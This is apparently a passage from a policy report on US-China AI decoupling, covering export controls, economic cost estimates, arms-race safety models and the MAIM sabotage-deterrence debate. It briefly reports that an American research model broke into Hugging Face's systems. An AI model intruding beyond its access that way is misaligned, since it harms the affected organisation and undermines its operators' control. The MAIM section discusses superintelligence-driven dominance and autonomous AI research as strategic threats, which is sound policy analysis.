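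RUSI expected the cut-off to strengthen demands for AI "sovereignty", meaning national control over important systems. The June order added to the case for projects that were already planned or under way. The European Commission had recently proposed measures to expand Europe's cloud and AI capacity, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced plans for a British model, and the British government had launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies in April.

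### What a national alternative can achieve

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country can train its own frontier models and keep up. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a country that matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget flat would spend 29 percent as much as the leaders next year and 8 percent as much the year after.

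However, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's best model. Such a model is enough for a lot of defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and checking code, but perhaps not for stopping an attacker with a newer one.

National projects also tend to replace one form of dependence with another. About 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The European Union will own the buildings for its planned AI "gigafactories" but still import the chips, about 100,000 for each. It originally planned four or five gigafactories, and Xinhua reported in November that the number had risen to seven.

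Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights of a capable open model and own enough computing power to run it, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Most developed countries could afford this. At $30,000 a chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.9 million, though a national service would need many such systems. Governments should also negotiate guarantees of access to American models, with published criteria and advance notice. The Netherlands has more to offer in such talks than most countries, because American chip companies depend on ASML.

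They advise important users to have two suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier models, plus an open-weight fallback. Since they count only the United States and China as producers, following this advice literally would mean adding a Chinese supplier. Many allied governments would refuse that for sensitive work, but some might accept a Chinese model they run themselves.

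The argument's main weakness is that it relies heavily on one episode. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and will lobby against another cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### Chinese open models abroad

Singapore shows that a close partner of the United States may choose a Chinese model even when it has no dispute with Washington. Its national AI programme built earlier versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-east Asian languages, on American open models such as Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, including several that American models handled less well.

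Chinese open models are widely used, though the figures measure different things. RUSI describes Qwen as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones, according to the *Financial Times*. Microsoft, which competes with Chinese developers, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. These figures do not show that China leads in AI use overall, because a download may not lead to continued use and none of them includes paying customers of closed American models.

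Most of this adoption came before June 2026, which suggests that price, language support and the freedom to adapt a model mattered more than fear of an American cut-off. That fear may matter more now. In November, less than a year after joining Pax Silica, Singapore became one of the five countries for which BIS requires chip licences because of diversion risk.

Downloads of Chinese models such as Qwen reduce American leverage more than they increase China's. An American threat to withdraw a model is less effective against a government that can use Qwen instead. China cannot switch off a copy of Qwen in a Singaporean data centre, though it could withhold the next version. Chinese developers also benefit from having more engineers who know their models and build tools for them.

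### Whether tiered access binds allies or drives them away

Tiered access means giving some countries or organisations better models, or earlier access to them, than others. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for it, such as letting vetted experts use a model without its safeguards. It can also give Washington influence, since a government will give something in return for a higher tier. But RUSI warns that secret criteria and sudden exclusions will push other countries towards sovereign projects and open models, including Chinese ones.

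A threat against an ally succeeds under the same condition as one against Beijing: (*p* − *q*) × *L* must exceed *C*. Here *p* and *q* are the ally's chances of losing access if it refuses an American request and if it agrees. If a government puts *p* at 60 percent and *q* at 10 percent, it should accept a concession up to half as harmful as losing access. If the June order raises its estimate of *q* to 40 percent, it should accept one only up to a fifth as harmful. The order annoyed allies and also weakened Washington's influence over them, because it came with no request that an allied government could have met to keep its access.

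The Gulf agreements worked better because the conditions were clearer and the chips had no good substitute. Tiered access therefore gives Washington the most power over allies when it covers chips rather than models and follows known rules rather than changing without notice.

So far allies have complained more than they have left. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while Fable was still switched off, and ChinaTalk notes that America's alliances had already survived threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. But leaving takes time, as satellite navigation shows. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, which opened in 2016. European phones now use both. An ally that treats AI the same way would keep paying for American models and hold a downloaded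 model in reserve. That might cost American companies few sales but greatly weaken Washington's threat to cut off access.

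## What partial and full separation would gain and cost

American controls cover chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing, and for 18 days in June 2026 they also covered two models. American and Chinese developers still share code, recruit graduates of the same universities and rely on suppliers in each other's countries. Soft decoupling would keep most of these ties, while hard decoupling would end nearly all of them. No government has published a plan for hard decoupling in AI, so the last column of the table below follows from the definition of the term.

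### Eight ties between the two AI systems

| Tie | Early December 2026 | Under soft decoupling | Under hard decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington licenses some older Nvidia chips; Beijing keeps most out | A ban on the best chips, sales of weaker ones | No American AI chips, design software or tools for China |
| Cloud | New chips for foreign data centres need a licence if Chinese companies will get significant computing | Licences with checks on customers | No Chinese customers on American chips anywhere |
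| Models | American developers refuse most Chinese customers; Americans can use Chinese models | The same, plus limits on Chinese models in sensitive work | Bans in both directions, including on open weights |
| Open-source code | Developers in both countries share it freely | No change | Separate code, websites and standards |
| Research | Some joint papers | Screening of partners with military links | No joint projects or shared conferences |
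| Talent | Many leading researchers in American labs studied in China | Vetting for the most sensitive jobs | No visas or jobs for Chinese AI researchers |
| Investment | US rules ban some stakes in Chinese AI; Beijing blocks some foreign purchases | The same, with clearer exceptions | Sale of all remaining stakes |
| Material inputs | American factories need Chinese rare earths; Chinese chipmakers need foreign memory and tools | Second suppliers and stockpiles | Separate supply chains, from mines to magnets |

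Investment is already well on the way to separation. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and required them to report investments in developers of models above 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is above the higher threshold and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is below it.

Open-source code has barely separated. Most researchers build models with PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Chinese developers can download it as easily as Americans can download Alibaba's Qwen models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT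 or Claude directly, but it shows that hard decoupling would take tools away from American programmers too.

Washington may also gain an informal way to influence what developers share. In November Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Officials could press Nvidia, which needs export licences, to remove Chinese models from the site. Chinese developers would still have ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs.

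### Research ties and Chinese researchers in American labs

Joint AI papers by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index, but their number had almost stopped growing by 2021. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, *Wired* found authors from both countries' institutions on 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025, or 2.7 percent. Ending these collaborations would directly affect few papers. Most knowledge passes between the two countries when researchers read each other's work, and hard decoupling could stop that only if both countries also stopped publishing.

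Han, Jiang and Mei used patents, which offer a longer record, to measure how far US and Chinese technologies had separated. They found growing integration over the first two decades of this century. The trade fights that began in 2018 therefore interrupted a long trend toward integration.

Researchers tie the two countries together much more than joint papers do. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked in the United States, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born. No public count shows how many of them were born in China, but one indication is that seven of the 11 researchers Meta announced when it launched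 its superintelligence lab in 2025 were born there.

The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still doing research in the United States in 2025.

In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 42 percent of the world's top researchers worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. If half of the Chinese-educated researchers among those in the United States moved to China, the American share would fall to about 34 percent and the Chinese share would rise to about 36 percent. A shift this large is unlikely, because many of them have become American citizens and others would go to Canada or Britain, but chip controls could not easily make up for the loss.

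The conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding showed that the security risk is also real. A developer can reduce it by limiting who can copy weights or chip designs, regardless of nationality. Excluding Chinese citizens would stop some spies but not those of other nationalities, and it would keep out far more legitimate researchers than spies.

### What the economic models estimate

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published one of the first detailed estimates. Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, simulated a near-total end to high-tech trade between rival "hubs". They added up three kinds of loss:

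- **Trade:** exporters lose customers, and importers pay more for substitutes.
- **Misallocation:** workers and capital move into industries where they produce less.
- **Knowledge:** companies learn less from research done abroad.

The results depend heavily on whether other countries have to join the bloc of the hub they trade with most. These are the long-run changes in output from misallocation alone, in percent:

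| Who separates | Others must choose a side | China | United States | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the US | No | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| China and the US | Yes | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| China and the OECD | No | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| China and the OECD | Yes | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

If China and the United States split and every other country has to choose a side, Germany loses nearly five times as much as the United States, which helps explain why allies resist American pressure to choose. When all three kinds of loss are included, many economies lose around 5 percent of GDP.

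Losing foreign knowledge would hurt the United States more than misallocation would. Cerdeiro and colleagues estimate that foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in each leading country between 2000 and 2013. They assume that the flow of knowledge between the separated countries stops for eight years and then recovers.

The IMF model is of limited use for assessing AI in particular. Its two high-tech sectors are transport equipment and a combined electronics and machinery sector, so cars count as high-tech along with graphics chips. It doesn't cut trade in services, so it leaves out restrictions on cloud computing and API access. It also omits foreign investment and any industrial policy that governments adopt in response, although China's chip industry is largely a product of such policy.

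Learning has a larger role in a 2022 model by Góes and Bekkers, published as a World Trade Organization staff paper. In the model, companies get new ideas from their suppliers, so a country that loses its most productive suppliers also innovates more slowly. Góes and Bekkers divide the world into an Eastern and a Western bloc based on countries' votes at the United Nations, then raise trade costs until 98 percent of trade between the blocs disappears. By 2040, the median loss of real income is 4 percent in the West and 10.5 percent in the East. The world as a whole loses about 5 percent.

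Góes and Bekkers also modeled a cut to trade in electronic equipment alone. Losses in the Eastern bloc then range from 0.4 to 1.9 percent, compared with 8 to 12 percent when all trade stops. This is the closest any of these models comes to estimating the losses from soft decoupling, and the estimate is fairly low. But electronic equipment includes phones and televisions, so even this version cuts far more trade than a policy aimed at AI would.

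The model assumes that ideas spread only through traded goods and services. It leaves out what Chinese engineers learn from published papers, American employers and downloaded programs, so it may overstate how much China would lose. China also grew faster between 2004 and 2019 than the model projects.

The Cold War is the main historical precedent for hard decoupling. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (2024) estimates that without the trade costs of the Iron Curtain, the median Eastern country would have been nearly 1 percent better off each year, and Western countries would have gained much less. In this study and the Góes and Bekkers model, the poorer bloc loses more, which a restrictionist could call a relative gain for Washington. But China is a much more important trading partner for the West than the Soviet Union was.

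Later estimates cover broader policies. Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of De-Risking*, found that there would be significant permanent costs if China and the OECD countries relied less on each other's goods. Rogelberg (2026), in *Trump has tried to decouple from China*, reports the consultancy EY-Parthenon's estimate that the United States would have to invest an extra $13.7 trillion over 25 years to stop relying on China in its most exposed industries. That is about $550 billion a year, or three-quarters of the $725 billion that Graylin and Rosenwasser say the largest cloud companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. EY-Parthenon's Mats Persson does not expect governments and companies to invest that much. The estimate covers roads, training and many kinds of factory, so it is a poor guide to the cost of separating AI alone.

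None of these models includes the greater security that the policy is supposed to bring. They also assume technology improves at roughly its past pace. If AI greatly speeds up growth or research, a lead in AI could be worth far more than a few percent of GDP, and losing access to good chips or researchers could cost far more too.

### What happened to companies under export controls

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, provides evidence from actual controls. It compares 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on its restricted lists with similar companies that did not sell to those customers.

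The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent after adjusting for market movements, which cost the average company $857 million in market value and the group about $130 billion. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. Over the next three years they did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The Chinese companies on the lists did better, because they found Chinese suppliers and seem to have bought more from foreign ones.

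The policy was designed as soft decoupling, but American suppliers also cut ties that the rules allowed. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, even excluding those on the lists. The suppliers may have feared that buyers would resell to a listed firm, or that more controls would follow.

The study covers restrictions on named customers, mostly before the AI boom, so it can't show what a ban on a whole class of chips does to a company with more orders than it can fill. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli) found that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares also had lower and more volatile returns.

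### Whether Chinese sales pay for American research

Supporters of chip sales argue that Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) puts numbers on the claim. ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. It starts from the $77 billion of chips that American firms sold in China in 2024, assumes that some share of these sales disappears, and multiplies the loss by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that the industry spends on research:

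| Policy | Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost revenue | Lost research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Chinese companies on the Entity List | 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion |
| Limited decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion |
| Deeper decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion |

ITIF estimates that full decoupling would cut the industry's research spending by 24 percent and the number of jobs it supports by over 80,000. It also estimates that South Korean companies would gain more of the lost sales than Chinese ones.

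The fixed percentage is the weak point because it assumes that every company spends the same share of each extra dollar on research, and that a chip not sold in China goes unsold. Neither assumption holds for Nvidia. It spent $12.9 billion on research in its financial year to January 2025, or 9.9 percent of revenue. At that rate, losing all $17 billion of that year's Chinese sales would have cut research spending by about $1.7 billion. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 alone, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

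Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, twice as much as a year earlier and more than ITIF expected the whole American industry to lose in a year of full decoupling. Licensed sales to China of chips from the H200's generation provided about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*), assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China (secwatch.observer).

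Nvidia loses profit when it can't sell to China, a market Huang has said could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. But there is no sign that the lost sales limit its research while customers elsewhere will buy nearly everything it can make.

The claim is more convincing for companies that depend more on China. Lam Research, which makes chip-etching machines, earned 42 percent of its revenue there in the year to June 2024. Even so, the suppliers in the New York Fed study cut jobs after losing Chinese customers but did not significantly cut capital spending. Capital spending differs from research, but both are long-term investments. Nvidia could also become more vulnerable if demand for AI chips fell, because Huawei would by then have had years of Chinese orders to learn from.

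### The case for hard decoupling

Buyers get around partial limits, partly because enforcing them requires officials to measure each chip, find out who rents a data centre and trust promises from buyers they can't inspect. Under a complete ban, a customs officer who found any American AI server on its way to China would know that the shipment was illegal. Chinese developers would also lose their legal supplies, including the weaker Nvidia chips they have ordered in bulk.

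The United States also depends on China, which used its control of rare earths in 2025 to get American restrictions suspended. If American factories could buy rare-earth magnets elsewhere, Washington could keep its chip limits without worrying about car plants closing. A supporter of hard decoupling would add that China is replacing American technology anyway, so the United States should separate while it still has the lead.

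The record on leaks gives this argument only limited support. Smugglers moved large numbers of H100s into China despite a near-total ban on selling them there. A wider ban would increase the range of goods that officials have to police and smugglers can sell. It would also depend on countries such as Germany and South Korea, which could lose more from it than the United States. Both sides would still have access to the open weights and papers that each has already published.

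The mineral argument is stronger, but it supports only partial separation, because the United States can build mines and magnet plants without expelling researchers or banning Chinese code. And if Washington cut its remaining ties in 2027, Beijing could stop mineral exports before the large new American magnet plant is due to open in 2028.

### The case for soft decoupling

Partial separation costs less than full separation in every estimate that compares them. It also lets Americans see what their rivals can do. US government testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability because Moonshot had published the weights. A cloud company with Chinese customers can tell the US government how much computing those customers use, while the operator of a data centre full of Huawei chips reports only to Beijing. Partial separation also preserves ties that Washington can threaten to cut.

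Bateman also argues that the government should keep its options open because nobody yet knows how important AI will be or how fast it will develop. The domestic investment he favours would pay off whether or not the two countries later separated completely.

Supporters of hard decoupling have good answers to some of these objections. Much of what Americans can see of Chinese AI depends on Chinese choices, because Moonshot could keep publishing after a complete break and Beijing could stop it at any time. American developers already gave up most of their view of Chinese customers when they closed those customers' accounts. The leverage from finished chips also looks small now that Beijing turns away H200s, although high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools still provide some.

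Soft decoupling may also go further than a government intends. American suppliers and South-east Asian lenders pulled back further or sooner than any rule required. A government that wants to cut only a few ties has to tell companies clearly which ones it intends to keep and then leave those alone for several years, which Washington has not managed to do since 2022.

Soft decoupling clearly costs less than hard decoupling. Whether hard decoupling is worth the extra cost depends on how much more delay it would cause and whether that delay would come when it mattered.

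### How the lag and the timeline change the choice

Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and military power as much as the industrial revolution did, is either two years or 15 years away. China is either three months or 18 months behind. The example uses four assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- Under soft decoupling, the lag stays as it is.
- Hard decoupling adds three months to the lag in each of the first two years. China then replaces what it has lost, and the extra delay disappears by the tenth year.
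- Hard decoupling costs the United States 1 percent of GDP a year more than soft decoupling, or about $300 billion.
- The United States needs a nine-month lead when transformative AI arrives, to test the systems and repair its networks before a rival has them.

| Lag now | Transformative AI arrives in | Lead under soft | Lead under hard | Extra cost of hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 years | 3 months | 9 months | $0.6 trillion |
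| 3 months | 15 years | 3 months | 3 months | $4.5 trillion |
| 18 months | 2 years | 18 months | 24 months | $0.6 trillion |
| 18 months | 15 years | 18 months | 18 months | $4.5 trillion |

Hard decoupling determines whether the United States has enough of a lead only when China's lag is short and transformative AI is close. If the lag is 18 months, the United States has enough of a lead with or without hard decoupling. If transformative AI is 15 years away, the United States accepts the downsides of decoupling for a delay that will have worn off by the time it matters.

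A president would not know which case applied. Suppose the lag is three months, and the president sees a 30 percent chance that transformative AI is two years away and a 70 percent chance that it is 15. Hard decoupling would then cost an average of $3.3 trillion for a 30 percent chance of reaching the nine-month lead, so it would pay off only if that lead were worth more than about $11 trillion to the United States.

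If the president could restore the ties after two years, the cost would be $0.6 trillion in both cases, and the lead would need to be worth only $2 trillion. But Cerdeiro and colleagues warn that separate technical standards could make the ties increasingly difficult to restore. Researchers who had built careers in Beijing might not come back. Tightening a soft decoupling later is easier than undoing a hard one, though a government that waits loses some of the delay.

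The assumption about fading matters most. If the extra six months lasted as well as the effects of the ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have, hard decoupling would also reach the nine-month target in the 15-year case. But that ban is a single narrow control on a product that is exceptionally hard to copy. Its lasting effects support choosing the right chokepoint, which a government can do without cutting the other ties.

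Hard decoupling would also add much less than six months to the US lead if Chinese developers are close behind mainly because they use limited resources more efficiently, rather than because they rent American chips and copy American models' answers.

Most measurements for 2026 put the real lag at four to eight months. If it is six, the United States needs three more months of lead to reach the target in this example. Better enforcement against rented and diverted chips might add those months with far less harm than ending research ties or risking a cut-off of minerals within the same two years. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to limit computing more strictly, but a weak reason to cut all other ties.

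If transformative AI is 15 years away, many of the people who will build it are still in school, some of them in China. Whether they can study and work in the United States may then matter more than how many H200 chips Alibaba received in 2026.

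## Arms racing, escalation and safety cooperation

The estimates of decoupling's cost leave out its effect on the risk of a war or a serious AI accident. American pressure could raise those risks if China responds by rushing its own AI projects or attacking American ones, but it could lower them if American developers use a longer lead to make their systems safer.

### Leads, hostility and haste

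Political scientists speak of a "security dilemma" when one state arms to protect itself and its neighbours arm in response because they cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack. Chip controls can work the same way. Officials in Beijing could easily see a plan for dominance in Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible", or in Amodei's call for democracies to gain military superiority. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. American officials are just as suspicious of China's policy of combining civilian and military research.

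The race began before the controls, however. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how a lead and hostility together affect safety when two teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety work slows the team down by *s*. The leader starts with an advantage of Δ. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if a team does not mind its rival winning, to 1, if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

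A follower that overtakes the leader has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it has a chance *s* of an outcome worth only 1 − *e*. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
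| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Chip controls may change both the lead and enmity. If they double the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 40 percent. Supporters of controls tend to focus on the lead and opponents on enmity. Nobody has measured how much the controls affect either.

The model also treats each country as a single team, but American developers race each other. A longer lead over China therefore gives them time for safety work only if a law or an agreement stops them from using it to build the next model. None of the export rules does that. A Chinese developer that is short of chips may also cut safety testing before it cuts training.

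### Trade, war and Taiwan

Trade can discourage war because both sides would lose it by fighting. A government that has already lost most of its trade with a rival has less to lose by fighting. But Britain and Germany traded heavily and still went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations matter more than current trade, because a state that expects to lose vital supplies has a reason to fight before it weakens. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and Japan attacked within months. A chip ban is less urgent than an oil embargo because China can keep using the chips it has, but the same reasoning applies to a slow decline.

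Taiwan is the most likely place for such a war, because Beijing claims the island and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Some critics think the chip controls make an attack more likely. When Chinese companies could buy whatever TSMC made, an invasion that stopped its factories would have hurt China too. Now that China can't legally buy the best of those chips, it would lose less than before, and much less than the United States.

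By the estimates Feith cited, American production of AI computing power in 2026 is between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. If nine-tenths of the American supply depends on Taiwan, losing that share would cut the ratio to roughly 4 to 11. The United States would keep the chips it had already installed, so its lead in total computing power would shrink gradually.

The opposite argument is that controls make an attack less attractive. They slow the development of AI that China's armed forces could use, and they leave Chinese chipmakers dependent on foreign tools and memory that a war would cut off. Capturing TSMC's factories would gain Beijing little, because they need constant supplies and servicing from abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, so it retains a stake in the island's factories.

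*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats dependence on Taiwan as a serious American weakness and argues for making more chips in the United States. TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona site. New plants there would reduce what China could achieve by attacking Taiwan, but would also give Washington less reason to defend the island.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and Chinese leaders treat it as a matter of sovereignty. Export controls probably affect the risk of invasion less than the military balance or Taiwanese politics does. They would matter more if Chinese leaders came to believe AI was about to give the United States a permanent advantage.

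### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses that situation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt wrote the foreword to Bateman's 2022 study, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out. The paper proposes a three-part plan.

**Deterrence** rests on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It has three premises:

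1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could cripple it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and most developers have weak security.

A state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect sabotage, which should discourage it from trying. Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

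**Nonproliferation** means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Its tools include chip tracking and location checks. China shares this interest, so nonproliferation is a different aim from denying chips to China.

**Competitiveness** means building up American economic and military strength, including domestic chip production.

The first and third parts conflict if the United States pulls ahead quickly, because that gives China a reason to sabotage American projects while it still can. A small, steady gap gives neither country much reason to attack. Someone who accepts the premises of MAIM should therefore worry about Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead.

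### Objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that a government could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would watch chips and data centres but could miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. They could also see a stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. Each side might then strike early for fear that the other was about to.

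False alarms are a serious problem even for good intelligence services. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival has started a dangerous project. Suppose also that the service detects 90 percent of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance of a real alarm in a given year is then 4.5 percent and of a false one 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three are false.

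In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger would exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think mistakes would be less likely with open threats, talks and inspections than with secrecy. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both essays and is funded by his organisation.

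The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. A state could advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. They add that vague threats can still deter, since no country has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that shut down its power grid.

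The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a blackout, but outsiders might not notice when a laboratory went from using AI to help its researchers to letting AI do the research. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections say a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, but if it took days, the red line would be of little use.

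Even with a clear threshold, the threat might not persuade anyone to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. In the earlier condition for a successful threat, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, that would make *L*, the loss from sabotage, about equal to *C*, the loss from stopping. If the two are equal, the state has no reason to stop, even if continuing would make an attack certain.

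MAIM works better if states have to give up less. Suppose giving up only autonomous AI research would be a fifth as bad for a state as being sabotaged. The threat then succeeds if restraint lowers the chance of an attack by more than 20 percentage points. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly recommend tying threats to especially risky kinds of development.

Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might fear American dominance less than nuclear retaliation. The United States could also hide its projects, strengthen its data centres and threaten massive retaliation, though Wildeford and Delaney call this risky. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example also supports the critics, because Iran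 responded to American strikes in June 2025 by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar.

Some RAND researchers would rather make it less important which state builds human-level AI first. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger to the belief that the first state to do so will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they recommend making the United States more resilient, so that it can withstand a rival's progress without attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance. In the racing model, this amounts to lowering *e*. It seems the safest of these strategies as long as defences can keep up with the best AI, which nobody can guarantee.

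### What the two governments have agreed

Beijing and Washington have written down a few commitments on AI, and officials have described others:

| Date | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries |
| September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written summaries |
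| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Written promise to conclude one |
| November 2026 | AI "guardrails" | Remarks by President Trump |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Treasury Secretary Bessent's account |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment has no inspections or penalties, and it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still provide the false warning that leads a president to make that decision. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May, where Chinese officials also protested against American technology restrictions.

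The September 2026 commitments followed Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing calls it AI and promises one "in November 2026". It is unclear whether the November talks in Shenzhen counted as that exchange.

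Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

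The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries agree on little else. If an American company's research model broke into a Chinese power company, as one did at Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the written commitment does not define an incident or require anyone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

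The Shenzhen talks on 19 November produced less in writing. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for guardrails but gave no details. He also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Each leader had taken much the same position in September, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026).

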